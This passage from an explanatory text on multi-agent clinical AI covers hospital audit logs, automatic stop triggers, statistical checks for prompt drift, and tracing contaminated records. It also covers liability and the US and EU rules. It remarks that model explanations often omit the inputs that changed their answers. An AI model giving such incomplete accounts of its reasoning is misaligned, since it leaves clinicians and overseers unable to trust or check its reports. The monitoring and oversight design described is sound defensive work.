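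A hospital can't have a physician watch every discussion among agents, so it needs logs, automatic triggers and regular checks of a sample of discussions. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) warns that when consumer AI advice causes harm, no record exists outside the company's platform. A hospital can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the logs instead of leaving them with a vendor.

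The log should let a reviewer reconstruct a decision without running the models again, because a second run may give a different answer. For each case, it needs:

- the version of every model, prompt, tool and software rule
- the exact text each agent received, including retrieved documents and tool results
- the initial votes, every message and the final votes
- everything the checks flagged, removed or blocked
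- what the clinician saw, decided and changed
- every place to which the system sent its output

An agent's explanation can't replace this log, because models' explanations often omit the text that changed their answers. The log also contains a lot of patient data, so the hospital has to restrict and record access to it.

Some events should stop a case or the whole group immediately:

| Event | Response |
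|---|---|
| A patient identifier does not match | Stop the case |
| A decisive test result is missing from its source system | Hold the recommendation and alert a clinician |
| Several cases rely on a document that proves to be false | Block the document and review every case that read it |
| A model or prompt changes without a new test | Return to the tested version |
| The log stops recording | Stop the group |
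| A clinician confirms a severe error | Stop the group until someone has found the cause |

Other problems appear only as a trend. Suppose the invented hospital's group handles 200 cases a week and normally defers 20% of them, or about 40. A trigger set at 25 or fewer deferrals would go off by chance in less than 1% of weeks. If someone changed the chair's prompt and the deferral rate fell to 10%, as with the quick chair in the earlier tests, the trigger would have about a 90% chance of detecting the change in the first week. It would not detect one contaminated record, because a single case barely affects the weekly count.

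The hospital also needs to check cases that raised no alarm. If 1% of the issued recommendations contain a severe error, a random sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of these. Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the group's recommendation, or they may accept the same errors as the clinicians who used it.

Stopping the group is safe only if the hospital can work without it. Staff should practise working without it and know who has the authority to stop it at night or on a weekend.

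### Finding and correcting contaminated records

Once someone discovers a false statement, the hospital has to find everything it influenced. If the group's recommendation for the man with the new hip went into his record, a scribe might have repeated it in the discharge letter, his family doctor might have received a copy, and an agent might have stored a lesson from the case. Correcting the original progress note would not change the letter, the copy or the stored lesson.

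The search is much easier if every output has an identifier and a list of the inputs behind it. The hospital can then proceed in this order:

1. Block the false statement, so that no agent reads it again, and pause automatic writing to the affected records.
2. Find every run in which an agent read the statement or something derived from it, even if the agent never cited it.
3. Put the patients in order of urgency. Active orders and recent treatment decisions come first. The hospital can rerun the other cases without the statement, several times each, to see whether the recommendation changes. A clinician should still review important decisions that seem unaffected.
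4. Cancel or change any orders that no longer make sense, and contact the patients and their doctors.
5. Mark the false entries as corrected and link them to the right information. The original text should stay available to investigators, but the agents should receive only the correction.
6. Delete lessons in stored memory that came from the affected cases, and send corrections to everyone outside the hospital who received a copy.
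7. Search the records for copied or reworded versions that have no identifier.

The last step will never be complete. A text search can find exact copies of a sentence but may miss versions that a clinician or model has reworded, and unauthorised agents may hold copies the hospital doesn't know about. Before launch, the hospital can rehearse the search with the harmless test phrases from the input map. It lets the system copy and summarise the phrases for a few days, then checks how many of the copies staff can find.

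### Who is responsible when no single agent made the error

In the hip replacement case, no agent invented anything, but the copied result got past all of them. An agent has no legal duties and can't compensate a patient, so responsibility has to fall on people and organisations:

- The clinician who copied the note may have to explain why it contained an old result without a date.
- The builder may have to explain why no agent or program compared the result with the imaging system.
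- The hospital may have to explain what it tested, what it told its staff and why it chose this use of the system.
- The model's developer may share responsibility if it concealed a known defect or changed the model without notice.
- The treating doctor may have to explain why a breathless patient who had recently had surgery did not get a scan.

*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles on such systems, eight of which are themselves reviews. It identifies the difficulty of tracing an error to one component as a central problem. It also cites evidence that people who work in teams with AI tend to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole gets the credit for successes. The remedies it found include tamper-resistant logs and formal agreements that divide responsibility among developers, the organisations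 that deploy a system, and its clinical users.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on who could have prevented the error with the information they had. A doctor who saw "no CT angiogram from this admission" and ignored it bears more responsibility than one who saw only three approvals. Requiring a doctor's signature does not ensure that the doctor can check the work. Courts may divide responsibility differently, and the rules vary by country.

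The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes it less important to identify the faulty agent. It treats software as a product and covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect or its link to an injury if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them.

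Before anything goes wrong, contracts should settle who can stop the group, who investigates an incident and who tells patients. They should also require vendors to hand over logs and announce model changes in advance.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Neither US device law nor the EU's rules on medical devices and AI have separate requirements for groups of agents. Regulators look at what the product as a whole is for, however many agents it contains.

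In the United States, decision-support software avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. That professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, without relying primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026.

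These conditions affect how a builder designs a group. A radiology agent that reads the scan itself performs a device function, whereas one that reads the radiologist's written report may not. A group that shows the clinician only a unanimous conclusion would probably fail the fourth condition, because the clinician can't review the reasons. Software for time-critical decisions may also fail it, because the clinician has little time to review them. This could easily apply to a suspected embolism in an emergency department. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption.

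In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device in class IIa or higher, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent body must assess devices in these classes. The AI Act treats AI systems that need such an assessment as high-risk.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logs and effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must monitor it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed changes to the timetable and to how the Act covers devices.

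Both systems can require a new review when a manufacturer changes a device significantly. Replacing the model that runs the chair agent, or giving that agent a new prompt that makes it decide faster, could be such a change even if every other agent stays the same.
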